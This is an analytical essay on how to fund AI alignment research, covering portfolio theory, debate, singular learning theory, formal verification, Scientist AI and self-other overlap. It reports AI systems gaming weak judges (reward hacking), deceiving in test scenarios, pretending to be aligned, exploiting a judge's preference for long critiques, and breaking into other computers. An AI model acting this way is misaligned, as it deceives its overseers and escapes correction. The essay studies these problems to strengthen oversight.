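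Teams competing for a prize may choose the same approach even when trying different ones would make a solution more likely. In a simplified example, two teams use a familiar approach with a 20 per cent chance of success. They succeed or fail together and split the prize, so each can expect 10 per cent of it on average. An unfamiliar approach has a 10 per cent chance of success, independent of the first. A team that switched to it could expect only 9 per cent of the prize, because both teams might succeed and have to share, so it has no reason to switch. But switching would raise the chance that somebody solves the problem from 20 to 28 per cent. The benefit would go to the rival, which would rarely have to share the prize and could expect 19 per cent of it. A funder that wants the problem solved could pay the team to switch.

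Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively concluded that competition makes research projects too similar, and remarked that this applies to academics too. Their model fits university researchers competing to publish first better than it fits AI companies, which can profit from their products whether or not they are first to solve alignment. The same paper also finds that competing teams often choose projects that are too risky, because an extreme result is more likely to win. The model supports funding approaches that differ from the ones already in use, but not choosing them because they are risky.

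### Which agendas to try first

A funder that cannot afford every agenda at once has to choose which order to fund them in. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves this problem for a searcher who tries options one at a time and in the end uses only the best.

In Weitzman's example, an organisation wants a cheaper way to make a product. Research on a technology called alpha costs 15, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Research on omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and an 80 per cent chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10 per cent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the organisation should begin with omega, because it can stop if omega succeeds and still try alpha if omega fails. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with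 alpha. The gain is small, but most people would guess that alpha should come first.

The general rule assigns each option a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to try the option. The searcher tries the option with the highest reservation price first and stops once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every untried option. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. If an option costs *c* and immediately yields a reward *R* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, its reservation price is *R* − *c*/*p*.

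This formula gives hits-based funding some support. A long shot with a very large reward can deserve an early trial even if a safer option has a higher expected value. Rewards from research are very uneven. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned 48 to 93 per cent of all profits in the samples studied.

If every success is worth the same, a funder should start with the agenda that has the highest chance of success per dollar. An agenda then gets no credit for being unconventional. Supporters of neglected approaches have to show either that these approaches offer a good chance of success for their cost, or that their success would be worth more than that of a mainstream agenda. The second claim is plausible for an agenda that would still work on systems far more capable than people, where RLHF probably would not, but much less so for one that only improves the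 behaviour of current models.

Weitzman also assumed independent options and no deadline. A deadline favours safer options, and an organisation with time to try only one of the two technologies should choose alpha. People who expect very capable AI within a few years therefore have good reason to fund agendas in parallel, but less reason to prefer the long shots among them. The best order is also harder to work out when options depend on each other. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour an option whose result would give a lot of information about the others, which for alignment would mean testing a widely shared assumption early.

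### Staged funding

A funder can support many agendas in parallel without giving them all large budgets from the start. In staged funding, the funder pays for cheap tests of many ideas, drops the weak ones, and spends more on the rest. When DuPont was looking for the material that became nylon, its chemists made 81 compounds in 1934 and carried five into further experiments. AE Studio describes a similar method of giving researchers engineers, management and computing power to find out quickly which ideas are real.

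Funding projects in stages saves money even if nobody learns anything from the failures. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of success and the funder wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. It could fund 60 projects at once. Scherer calculated that it is cheaper to fund rounds of 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects, stopping after the first round with a success. The funder would pay for about 23 projects on average, though it might have to wait six rounds.

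A few rounds give most of the benefit. In another of Scherer's calculations, each trial has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success yields 25 times the cost of a trial every year. If all the trials must take place in one year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 per cent chance of success. With two yearly rounds, the funder can plan for up to 174 trials and an 83 per cent chance, while the expected time rises only from 1 year to 1.4. Going from three rounds to four raises the chance of success by just 4 percentage points. Working in stages is even more worthwhile if researchers learn from failures.

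For alignment research, that suggests one broad round of small grants, then one or two larger rounds for the agendas that remain. Further money should depend on whether the research is working. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Those conditions protect the donor from paying for staff who are never hired, but they do not test whether any of Resolution's agendas is right.

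### Recognising a success

The argument so far depends on the funder being able to recognize a success. The Air Force could fly its prototypes, and Weitzman's searcher learns exactly what each option is worth by paying to try it. But an alignment method may pass every test on today's models and still fail on a more capable one, especially if the model has learned to behave well only while people are checking.

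Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of the methods that work and 10 per cent of those that don't. If a funder backs ten agendas, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing a method that works, it should expect 0.45 working methods and 0.95 non-working ones to pass. About two out of three methods that pass would therefore not work. Funding more agendas increases both numbers in proportion, so it makes finding a working method more likely without making a passing result more trustworthy. If developers then build a dangerous system because they trust a method that does not work, the larger portfolio may have done harm.

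A second, independent test of the same quality would reduce the share of failures among the methods that pass both to about one in five. Resolution plans something similar, using both mathematical theory and experiment to separate real progress from apparent progress. It acknowledges that its proofs will concern simplified models and cannot give full confidence. The two checks also have to fail for different reasons. If both assume the model is not hiding anything, they would miss the same deception. A large portfolio should therefore spend some of its budget on better tests, including agendas that would never produce an alignment method themselves.

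### When concentration is better

Splitting a budget also leaves less money for each agenda. Suppose $100 million could fund either one agenda or ten independent ones at $10 million each, and each of the ten had a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 40 per cent, so the single agenda is the better choice only if the extra money raises its chance from 5 per cent to above that. A tenfold increase in money would probably not do so, since the first money usually goes to the best people and experiments.

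The case for concentrating funding is more plausible where an agenda needs a minimum size to work at all. If a team must spend $50 million on engineers and computing power before it can test its main idea, ten grants of $10 million would fund no tests, while two of $50 million would fund two. Dasgupta and Maskin make the same exception, that a society should pursue only one project if the advantages of scale outweigh those of variety.

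Resolution argues that rigorous alignment research now has a minimum size of this kind. Its founders want to automate much of the research, which takes strong engineering and a lot of computing power. They also expect AI companies to withhold their best models from outside organisations with poor security, and one large organisation can spread the cost of good security over all its teams. The founders are arguing for their own organisation, but the costs are real, and a three-person team could not easily pay them.

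Another reason to concentrate is that some agendas may work only in combination. If a solution has two necessary parts, and two agendas each have an independent 20 per cent chance of supplying a different part, funding both gives a 4 per cent chance of success and funding either alone gives none. Resolution's founders give an example from their own work. A theory of how neural networks learn might show when to intervene during training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on scalable oversight (helping people judge work that is too hard for them to check directly) might supply that aim. The founders add that separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will do so very few times before superintelligence arrives.

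Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* describes how chemists reached ionic theory and the basic formulas of molecules by combining several approaches, each only partly right. If alignment research works the same way, the portfolio formula undervalues agendas that fail, because it doesn't count the useful part of their work. In that case, a funder should support several incomplete agendas and make sure the people working on them talk to each other.

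### One organisation or many

Combining agendas requires researchers to work closely together, and they then tend to pick up each other's assumptions. Scherer warns that an organisation running many trials may favour certain broad approaches, making its trials more likely to succeed or fail together than those of separate teams. AE Studio wants many separate organisations, which would reduce this problem, but each might be too small.

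As a compromise, Resolution gives a handful of research directors wide freedom over what their teams study, whom they hire and how they work, though all of them report to Geoffrey Irving. Its founders acknowledge that they could drift towards uniformity, the fault they find in the AI companies, and that they may take experienced researchers from smaller groups. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo fears that Resolution could become the rallying point for principled alignment research while keeping a restrictive intellectual environment. Resolution had withdrawn a job offer to Ngo over concerns that Ngo's public political opinions would make hiring harder. That gives Ngo a personal grievance, but the general worry is sound, because one large employer's hiring choices can narrow a small field.

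An organisation's projects can also all depend on the same belief. AE Studio thinks the alignment methods that last will be those that also make models more capable. If it chooses neglected approaches partly for that reason, most of them may be useless in a world where alignment makes models less capable. Resolution's agendas differ, but most of the benefit it expects depends on automating research successfully and soon. A government that funded only one of these organisations would be relying on that organisation's belief, however many projects it funded.

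OpenAI gave similar reasons for funding outsiders in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million contribution in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI wrote that frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and large amounts of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It also wanted outside teams to do "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods do not scale as it expects. A company has little to gain from admitting that its own approach may fail, so this is better evidence for variety than the same argument from an organisation seeking grants, although $7.5 million is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size to spend on insuring against that failure.

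The division of labour that OpenAI describes would leave a funding gap. UK AISI announced 60 grants in the first round of the Alignment Project, which typically pays between £50,000 and £1 million per project. Grants of this size let a funder support many different ideas for little money, because they are enough for a mathematician or a small team to test one, but they can't cover an agenda that can only be tested with frontier models, strong security and dozens of engineers. A public programme that made only such grants would depend on a company or a large donor to pay for the next stage, and they might prefer the agendas most similar to their own.

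## Agendas that seek theory and guarantees

Small public grants achieve more in alignment theory than in most other areas of alignment research. Theorists look for reasons to trust a system in situations where nobody has tested it. Developers cannot get such reasons by finding and fixing failures in existing models.

The most ambitious aim of these agendas is an asymptotic guarantee. Resolution defines this as an assurance that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if certain quantities, such as training time and the amount of data, are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but nobody has proved one for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to try. Instead, it wants to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

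### Debate

RLHF works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may be unable to when an AI system is more capable than they are. Debate is meant to help with this problem. One AI system gives an answer, another argues against it, and a person decides which one wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes a step that uses an outside software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only the version number, not the rest of the code. Developers reward the winner, so if the truth is easier to defend than a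 lie, both systems should learn to be honest.

A dishonest debater can still win if nobody can locate the false claim, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test tells Bob that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Bob probably challenges a range that contains no factor and loses the debate.

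Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice splits the claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until a person judges the last and simplest one. If neither side can find the flaw, Alice cannot show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, so she gains almost nothing by lying. The method accepts only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, so its main theorem was incorrect. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

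The same three, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, have since published a simpler and stronger set of rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with the claim that most papers on a question support some conclusion. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she says support the conclusion. Bob therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance of catching the lie by checking one of those papers at random, and at least a 94 per cent chance by checking ten. If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, a single error would overturn the claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can point out that the argument is too sensitive to error, and Alice loses.

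The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts, and it equals 4 in the first example. At each level, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false part, so in an argument with *d* levels, he has at least a 1 in ρ^*d* chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose the lie. Checking all of a three-level argument with 99 parts at each level would take about 970,000 judgments.

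Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The earlier rules guaranteed honest answers only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better without using knowledge of how the judge reaches an answer.

The best recent experiment is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the result. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 per cent and then held up through further training. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3 per cent, so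 debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing more, since the judge favoured long criticisms.

Debate has also modestly improved the accuracy of human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main comparison, the share who picked the true statement out of two rose from 41.3 per cent before a debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Random guessing would be right half the time, so one such judge would still give a poor training signal, but a weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3 per cent. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement.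 Among weaker AI judges, one improved from 85 to 90 per cent and another fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though chance could explain the fall.

Even a reliable judge would not be enough for a guarantee. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out four claims that a developer would have to defend:

- training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies;
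- debaters that play their best strategies make few errors;
- continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use;
- the setting is one where a few errors cannot cause a disaster.

Most debate theory concerns the second claim. The first claim is the main weakness, because a model might deliberately avoid trying strategies that training would reward, and nobody knows how to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues do not think a developer could make a strong case of this kind yet. The fourth claim excludes any use where one bad action could be catastrophic.

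Debate also needs at least one of the two AI systems to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which the Alignment Project supported, presents checks on a single untrusted system. In one version, the checker samples a few of the human judgments behind an answer. This works if errors in a small share of those judgments would not change the answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the checks more efficient by restoring the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. In a small experiment, the checker consulted the judge about 76 times to verify calculations that used the judge up to 67 million times. However, the judge was only a program for recognising handwritten digits. The method also fails if the AI system can leave itself notes that the rewinding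 does not erase.

Theory of this kind is cheap. Chen and colleagues are a team of three at MIT, and a few million pounds could probably support several teams of that size for some years. Public money could also fund large studies of human judges, including experts, because no theorem can establish how often people judge correctly. Training experiments on frontier models cost far more, and Google DeepMind already runs them.

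### Singular learning theory

Two models can give the same answers in every test and still work differently inside. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studied a simple case in which small networks learned to recognise correctly nested brackets. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers were equal. The same ambiguity would be dangerous in a system that could earn its reward either by helping users or by impressing them.

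Singular learning theory explains which solution a network is likely to learn. Many settings of a network's parameters give almost the same loss, which measures its errors on the training data. For each solution, the theory measures the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's. This volume scales roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the data determine all *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2. If some changes to the parameters don't affect the output, λ is lower and the solution is simpler in this sense.

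For an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting by how well it explains the data, the probability of a solution depends on this quantity:

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average loss. The solution with the lower *F* is more probable. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the odds between them are roughly *n* raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the simpler solution is about 10,000 times as likely.

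Wang and Murfet used the theory to choose training data that would favour either the counting solution or the nesting solution. They estimated how extra copies of each training example would change λ for each solution, then chose which examples to add. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data. With the original data, networks classified 31 per cent of the omitted strings correctly on average. One modified version reduced this to 0.4 per cent, because every network learned to count. Another raised it to 49.7 per cent. The researchers had meant the added examples to make counting more complex, but the examples made nesting simpler instead.

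The largest practical test so far concerns the models that score answers in RLHF. These models tend to give higher scores to long and neatly formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training examples of a scoring model with nine billion parameters and retrained it. The table shows how often the model ranked the correct answer first, using a simple version of the method and one that treated subjects such as code and chat separately.

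| Test | Ordinary training | Simple version | By subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct answer has the fancier style | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard: the wrong answer has the fancier style | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| A second benchmark, RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The simple version made the model much less sensitive to style, but no better at recognising correct answers overall. The weights also worked on a smaller and a larger model of the same family, so they probably reflect something about the data. But a rival method that needs no retraining gained up to 13.2 points on the hard questions, compared with 14.2 here, though it was tested on a different model. Singular learning theory therefore has a useful application, but not yet a clear advantage over simpler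 tools.

The theory's main weakness is that it describes an ideal learner, and real networks may learn differently. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. Wang and Murfet call the connection between the two a hypothesis, though their experiments give it some support.

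An outside test was only partly encouraging. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an open model with 154 saved stages of training. They identified which parts of the model match brackets by interfering with parts and observing the effect. They then checked whether the shape of the loss around each part changed as that part's importance changed. The correlation was 0.51, but it mostly reflected a trend across the whole model. The measure was also ordinary curvature, which researchers used long before singular learning theory. They also found that the standard way of estimating λ can move the parameters so far that the model's predictions change. Tighter settings avoid this, but the estimate then provides almost no information about the model.

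Many of the specialists in this theory now work at Resolution, which already has a large private grant. Public money would add more by paying university groups to test the specialists' claims, as Ji and colleagues did at the University of California, Los Angeles. Such groups need statisticians, GPU time, and open models with many saved training checkpoints.

### Heuristic arguments

Testing is a poor way to find very rare failures. If a model passes a million random tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in a million. It could still fail about 3,000 times in a billion decisions, and one of those failures might be catastrophic.

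Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit, want to calculate the chance of such a failure from the model's parameters. They start with the range of inputs the model will receive and work out, layer by layer, how often each internal value will be high or low. They treat two values as independent unless they know of a connection, and they correct the estimate when they discover one. Suppose a model would leak a password only if three internal conditions held at once, and each holds for one input in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, the model leaks the password once in a billion inputs. If two always occur together, the figure rises to once in a million.

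*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC, tests early methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular rare output, using too few runs to expect to see one. Extrapolating from the model's internal values worked better than ordinary sampling, but worse than a testing method that searches for inputs that cause the output and then corrects the estimate for that search.

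A heuristic argument is also weaker than a proof. Its estimate may be far too low if training has created a connection that nobody has noticed, and a model that misbehaves only in special circumstances would contain such a connection. Finding all the important connections in a large model may be as hard as understanding the model completely.

Few people work on this agenda, and most of their experiments need little computing power. According to Resolution, the research keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, and people from other parts of that field may be able to settle them. A public funder could pay mathematicians who have never worked on AI to try, but it would have to accept several years of work with no certainty of a usable tool.

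### Formal verification and Safeguarded AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement for every input the requirement covers, not just the inputs somebody tested. Through its Safeguarded AI programme, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to extend this method from software to systems that act in the physical world. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's backing at £59 million.

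The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system and its surroundings can behave, including what is uncertain. A specification lists what must or must not happen, and how likely a failure is allowed to be. A proof certificate shows that a controller, the program that makes the decisions, meets the specification in that world model.

For an electricity grid, the world model might cover demand, weather and the capacity of each line. The specification might require that the chance of an overload stay below one in a million per year. An AI system would propose a controller with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple program would check the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI system, because the checker would reject any invalid proof.

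ARIA first paid mathematicians to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write all these parts. Its brief to them describes specifications against which it would later verify AI systems. The programme's stated aim is now to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems that computers control. AI has therefore become mainly a tool for verifying other systems, and the priority is making society more resilient. ARIA is currently inviting proposals on cybersecurity. Its list of closed projects includes one on learning-theoretic AI safety, which is among the smallest agendas in Arb's count.

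The new direction takes advantage of a steep fall in the labor needed to write proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it found. The comparison overstates the saving, because the seL4 proofs show that the code does everything its specification requires, while many of the new proofs establish less. One, for example, shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, no team of human experts would have had the resources to write proofs for so many libraries.

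Verified software would make it harder for a misaligned AI system to break into other computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, but it would not align the system itself. Aligning it would require somebody to specify acceptable behaviour mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that for an instruction such as "do not manipulate people".

The world model is the other weak point. Suppose a proof limits the risk of failure to one in a million, but the world model has a 1 per cent chance of leaving out something vital. The proof then guarantees only that the total risk is at most about 1 per cent. This matters less for software, whose rules people wrote down exactly, than for a power grid or a hospital.

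Now that AI systems can write many of the proofs, public money should go mainly to specifications and world models. These require both mathematicians and engineers who know the particular industry, and they need regular revision as the real system changes. Companies have some reason to verify their own products but less reason to pay for shared open-source libraries, so this work fits the public-good argument well.

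### Scientist AI

An AI agent may deceive people when deception helps it reach its goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI, which is meant to avoid this danger by having no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely another AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

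UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes two parts of the Scientist AI design that the Alignment Project is supporting. The first tracks where each piece of web data came from and how far to trust it. Ordinary language models learn to continue text, including text in which people lie or threaten one another. Scientist AI would instead treat a threat as evidence that somebody wrote a threat, which should make it less likely to learn to make threats itself. The second part divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow, and developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible.

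Scientist AI is at an earlier stage than debate or singular learning theory, and the case for it depends more on its design than on experimental results. People can still turn a good predictor into an agent. If they repeatedly ask it which action would most increase a company's profits and carry out each answer, the combination pursues profit even though the predictor has no goals of its own. Predictions can also change what they describe, as when a forecast of a bank failure causes a run on the bank. A developer would have to prevent the system from selecting forecasts for their effects.

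The cost depends on what a funder wants to learn. A grant of up to £1 million could pay for a test of whether tracking sources makes an existing open model less deceptive. But a Scientist AI that could judge the plans of frontier agents might have to be nearly as capable as those agents, and would then cost far more than that. A government that wanted the complete system would have to provide a lot of computing power for years, or persuade a company to share its own.

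### Do the theorems apply to real networks?

Agent foundations is even further from current practice. Its researchers try to define mathematically what an agent is, how it should reason about itself, and how it should deal with other agents that can predict its choices or read its code. They want to know what an aligned agent would be before anyone builds a very powerful agent. Resolution aims to combine some of these ideas with existing language models, but the field has little experimental evidence for them. Public money would mostly pay the salaries of a few mathematicians and philosophers over many years.

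Critics of all this work object that theorems about simplified learners may not hold for real networks. Singular learning theory describes ideal Bayesian learners, and debate theory describes players who have found their best strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should therefore focus on learning. Google DeepMind's experiment illustrates the problem, as its critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long criticisms before it learned to be helpful.

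Supporters reply that even incomplete theory can filter out bad ideas. According to UK AISI, complexity theory can show when an oversight method rewards the right behaviour, when it cannot work, and how large its errors could be. The obfuscated arguments problem exposed a fault in early debate methods before anyone relied on them. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method can efficiently check every calculation that relies on human judgment. They therefore concentrated on calculations that can tolerate a few mistakes.

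This reply is convincing for negative results. If a method fails even with ideal debaters and a perfect judge, it will probably fail with real ones, and a funder can learn this for the cost of a few salaries. A positive theorem is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a method is worth testing.

Theory may also arrive too late. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI with the steam engine, which needed a scientific theory before people could prevent disasters. But engineers built and sold steam engines for decades before physicists understood them. If very capable AI is only a few years away, a funder should favour theoretical work that can quickly rule out a method developers are about to use.

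## Agendas drawn from neuroscience, economics and physics

Computer scientists and mathematicians do most alignment research, so other disciplines may have useful ideas that the field has never examined. AE Studio's December 2023 list of ten neglected ideas drew heavily on neuroscience. According to *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a forum reply to the list, two of the ideas involved brain–computer interfaces. A third was reinforcement learning from neural feedback, in which AI systems would learn from people's brain activity instead of their stated preferences. A fourth combined neuroscience with interpretability. The table shows what has come of these ideas and of AE Studio's other main neglected approaches.

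| Idea | Work since | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the mechanisms that make people considerate | Self-other overlap | Less deception in simple tests |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Open-source tools and work with neurotechnology companies | Useful tools, but no settled plan for applying them to alignment |
| Reinforcement learning from neural feedback | None among the contributions AE Studio lists | None |
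| Neuroscience and interpretability | The closest is a study of self-modelling with Michael Graziano of Princeton | Networks that learned to predict their own internal states became simpler |
| Startups devoted to AI safety | An essay, some investments, and engineering for other alignment groups | Income and collaborations, but no new alignment method |
| Lobbying for public alignment funding | Meetings with officials and lawmakers | Three US government marketplaces list AE Studio's work as eligible for contracts |

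AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* explains that the company first hoped to make people intelligent enough to solve problems like alignment, but had concluded by 2022 that brain–computer interfaces would probably arrive too late. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* lists three recent papers from the programme, which cover self-other overlap, the application of ideas from mechanics to language models, and what models report about subjective experience. Of the three, the work on self-other overlap tries most directly to make a model behave better.

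### Self-other overlap

When people watch someone else in pain, their brains respond partly as if the pain were their own. This overlap is greater in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism and smaller in people with psychopathic traits. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tested whether creating a similar overlap inside a language model would make it less deceptive.

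They gave the model pairs of short, unfinished sentences. In one, "you" want to steal an item and have to suggest a room to "yourself". In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it, and you have to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers recorded the model's internal values at one layer as it read each sentence, then adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference:

*D* = (1/*m*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²

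Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the *m* values for the sentences about the model and about Bob, respectively. The objective does not refer to honesty or specify what the model should answer.

In the main test, the model plays a thief who knows which of two rooms contains an expensive item. Bob wants the same item and asks where it is. The researchers counted the answer as deceptive if the model pointed to the other room. They also tried simply asking the model to be honest. The table gives the rate of deception in the main test, the rate in two less similar scenarios after training, and the score on MT-Bench, a general test of ability marked out of 10.

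| | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Deception when asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Deception after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| "Escape room" scenario, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| "Treasure hunt" scenario, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench before and after | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

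Before training, all three models deceived at least 98 per cent of the time in the two extra scenarios. The larger models' new honesty therefore extended to different stories, while the smallest model's mostly did not. The larger models' MT-Bench scores fell by roughly 5 per cent. The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When Bob had seen an object in a different place, two of them always described his belief correctly, and the largest did so 95 per cent of the time.

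The researchers also trained a simple game-playing agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. The overlap alone was enough to tell deceptive agents from honest ones, almost perfectly over 100 to 500 episodes and perfectly over longer runs. If this held for large models, developers could use the overlap to detect deception, but these agents had only two hidden layers of 64 units each.

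Overlap may not explain the result. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the researchers' usual measure of overlap did not change. They found an increase only when they measured a different set of layers. The baseline rate of deception also depends on the wording of the test. Mistral deceived more often than chance only after the researchers told it to begin its answer with "I would". The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that deception in the same model fell from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent.

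A critic on LessWrong found the result unsurprising. A model with the goal of getting the expensive item would obviously send itself to the right room, so if training makes it treat Bob's question like its own, it will send Bob there too. Vaiana replied that the training sentences don't indicate which item is in which room, and that the training pushes both sets of internal values towards each other. The model could just as easily have become half honest or started deceiving itself, but honest answers prevailed in every model and nearly every scenario. This is a good reply, although it does not explain why they prevailed.

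The critic also pointed out that the researchers had not compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of honest answers. Vaiana agreed that they should probably do so, but said the aim had been to find out whether the method worked at all. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether overlap training improves on the much simpler method. Another criticism was that lying to a burglar has little in common with the deception that worries researchers, such as flattering users or pretending to be aligned during training. Vaiana mentioned early signs that overlap training makes models less likely to pretend to be aligned, but gave no figures, and conceded that the team had not shown that the method generalises robustly to other behaviour.

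There seems to be no independent replication so far, and the nearest follow-up is an alternative method. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, describe self-other overlap as "primarily intuition-driven" and object that it works only if researchers correctly identify where a model represents itself and others. Their system instead looks for other agents by testing which parts of its surroundings it can predict by imagining an agent like itself. In their experiment, an agent that had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid watched a different agent heading for an edge and a decoy moving at random. After about 35 rounds, the system could imitate the real agent almost perfectly, which required it to ignore the decoy. However, it learned only what the other agent was trying to do. They leave the separate problem of making an AI system care about that for later work.

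Companies neglect self-other overlap mainly because they already have other ways to train models to be honest, and nobody has shown that this one is better. A university group could compare the methods quickly and for very little money, since training all three models five times each took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor.

### Brain-inspired alignment

Self-other overlap borrows one feature of the brain, while supporters of brain-inspired alignment want to understand the whole system that makes most people care about others and build something like it into AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by neuroscientists and AI researchers, argues that people are an attractive model because they are the only known agents with general intelligence and can cooperate and explore the world safely. Its proposals include training AI systems on brain recordings, copying parts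 of the brain's architecture, and using neuroscience methods to study artificial networks.

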